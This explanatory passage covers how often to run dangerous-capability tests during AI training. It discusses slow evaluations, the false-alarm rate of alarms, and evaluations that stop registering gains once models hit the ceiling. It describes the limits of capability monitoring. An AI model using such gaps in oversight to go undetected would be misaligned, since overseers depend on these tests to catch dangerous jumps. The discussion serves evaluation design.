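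The most informative tests take too long to run at every checkpoint. Automated comparisons with earlier models take days, according to the Frontier Model Forum, while tests for specific dangerous skills can take up to a couple of weeks when a model is close to a threshold. Sixteen two-week tests in a row would take 32 weeks, longer than many training runs. Studies in which novices attempt a realistic task with and without a model's help need even more time and people. A more practical plan is to run quick tests throughout training and save the slow ones for clear warnings and for the model the company intends to release.

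False alarms also take time and money, and can make people ignore real warnings. Suppose one testing interval in a hundred contains a dangerous jump, and an alarm detects 90% of such jumps but also goes off in 5% of the other intervals. Only about 15% of its alarms would then be real. That may be acceptable if each alarm leads to a few days of extra testing, but not if each one stops a training run for weeks.

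No testing schedule can catch a jump in capability once models score at the test's ceiling. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of automated research no longer register gains in capability. Running those tests more often would produce the same scores, so the money would be better spent on harder tests.
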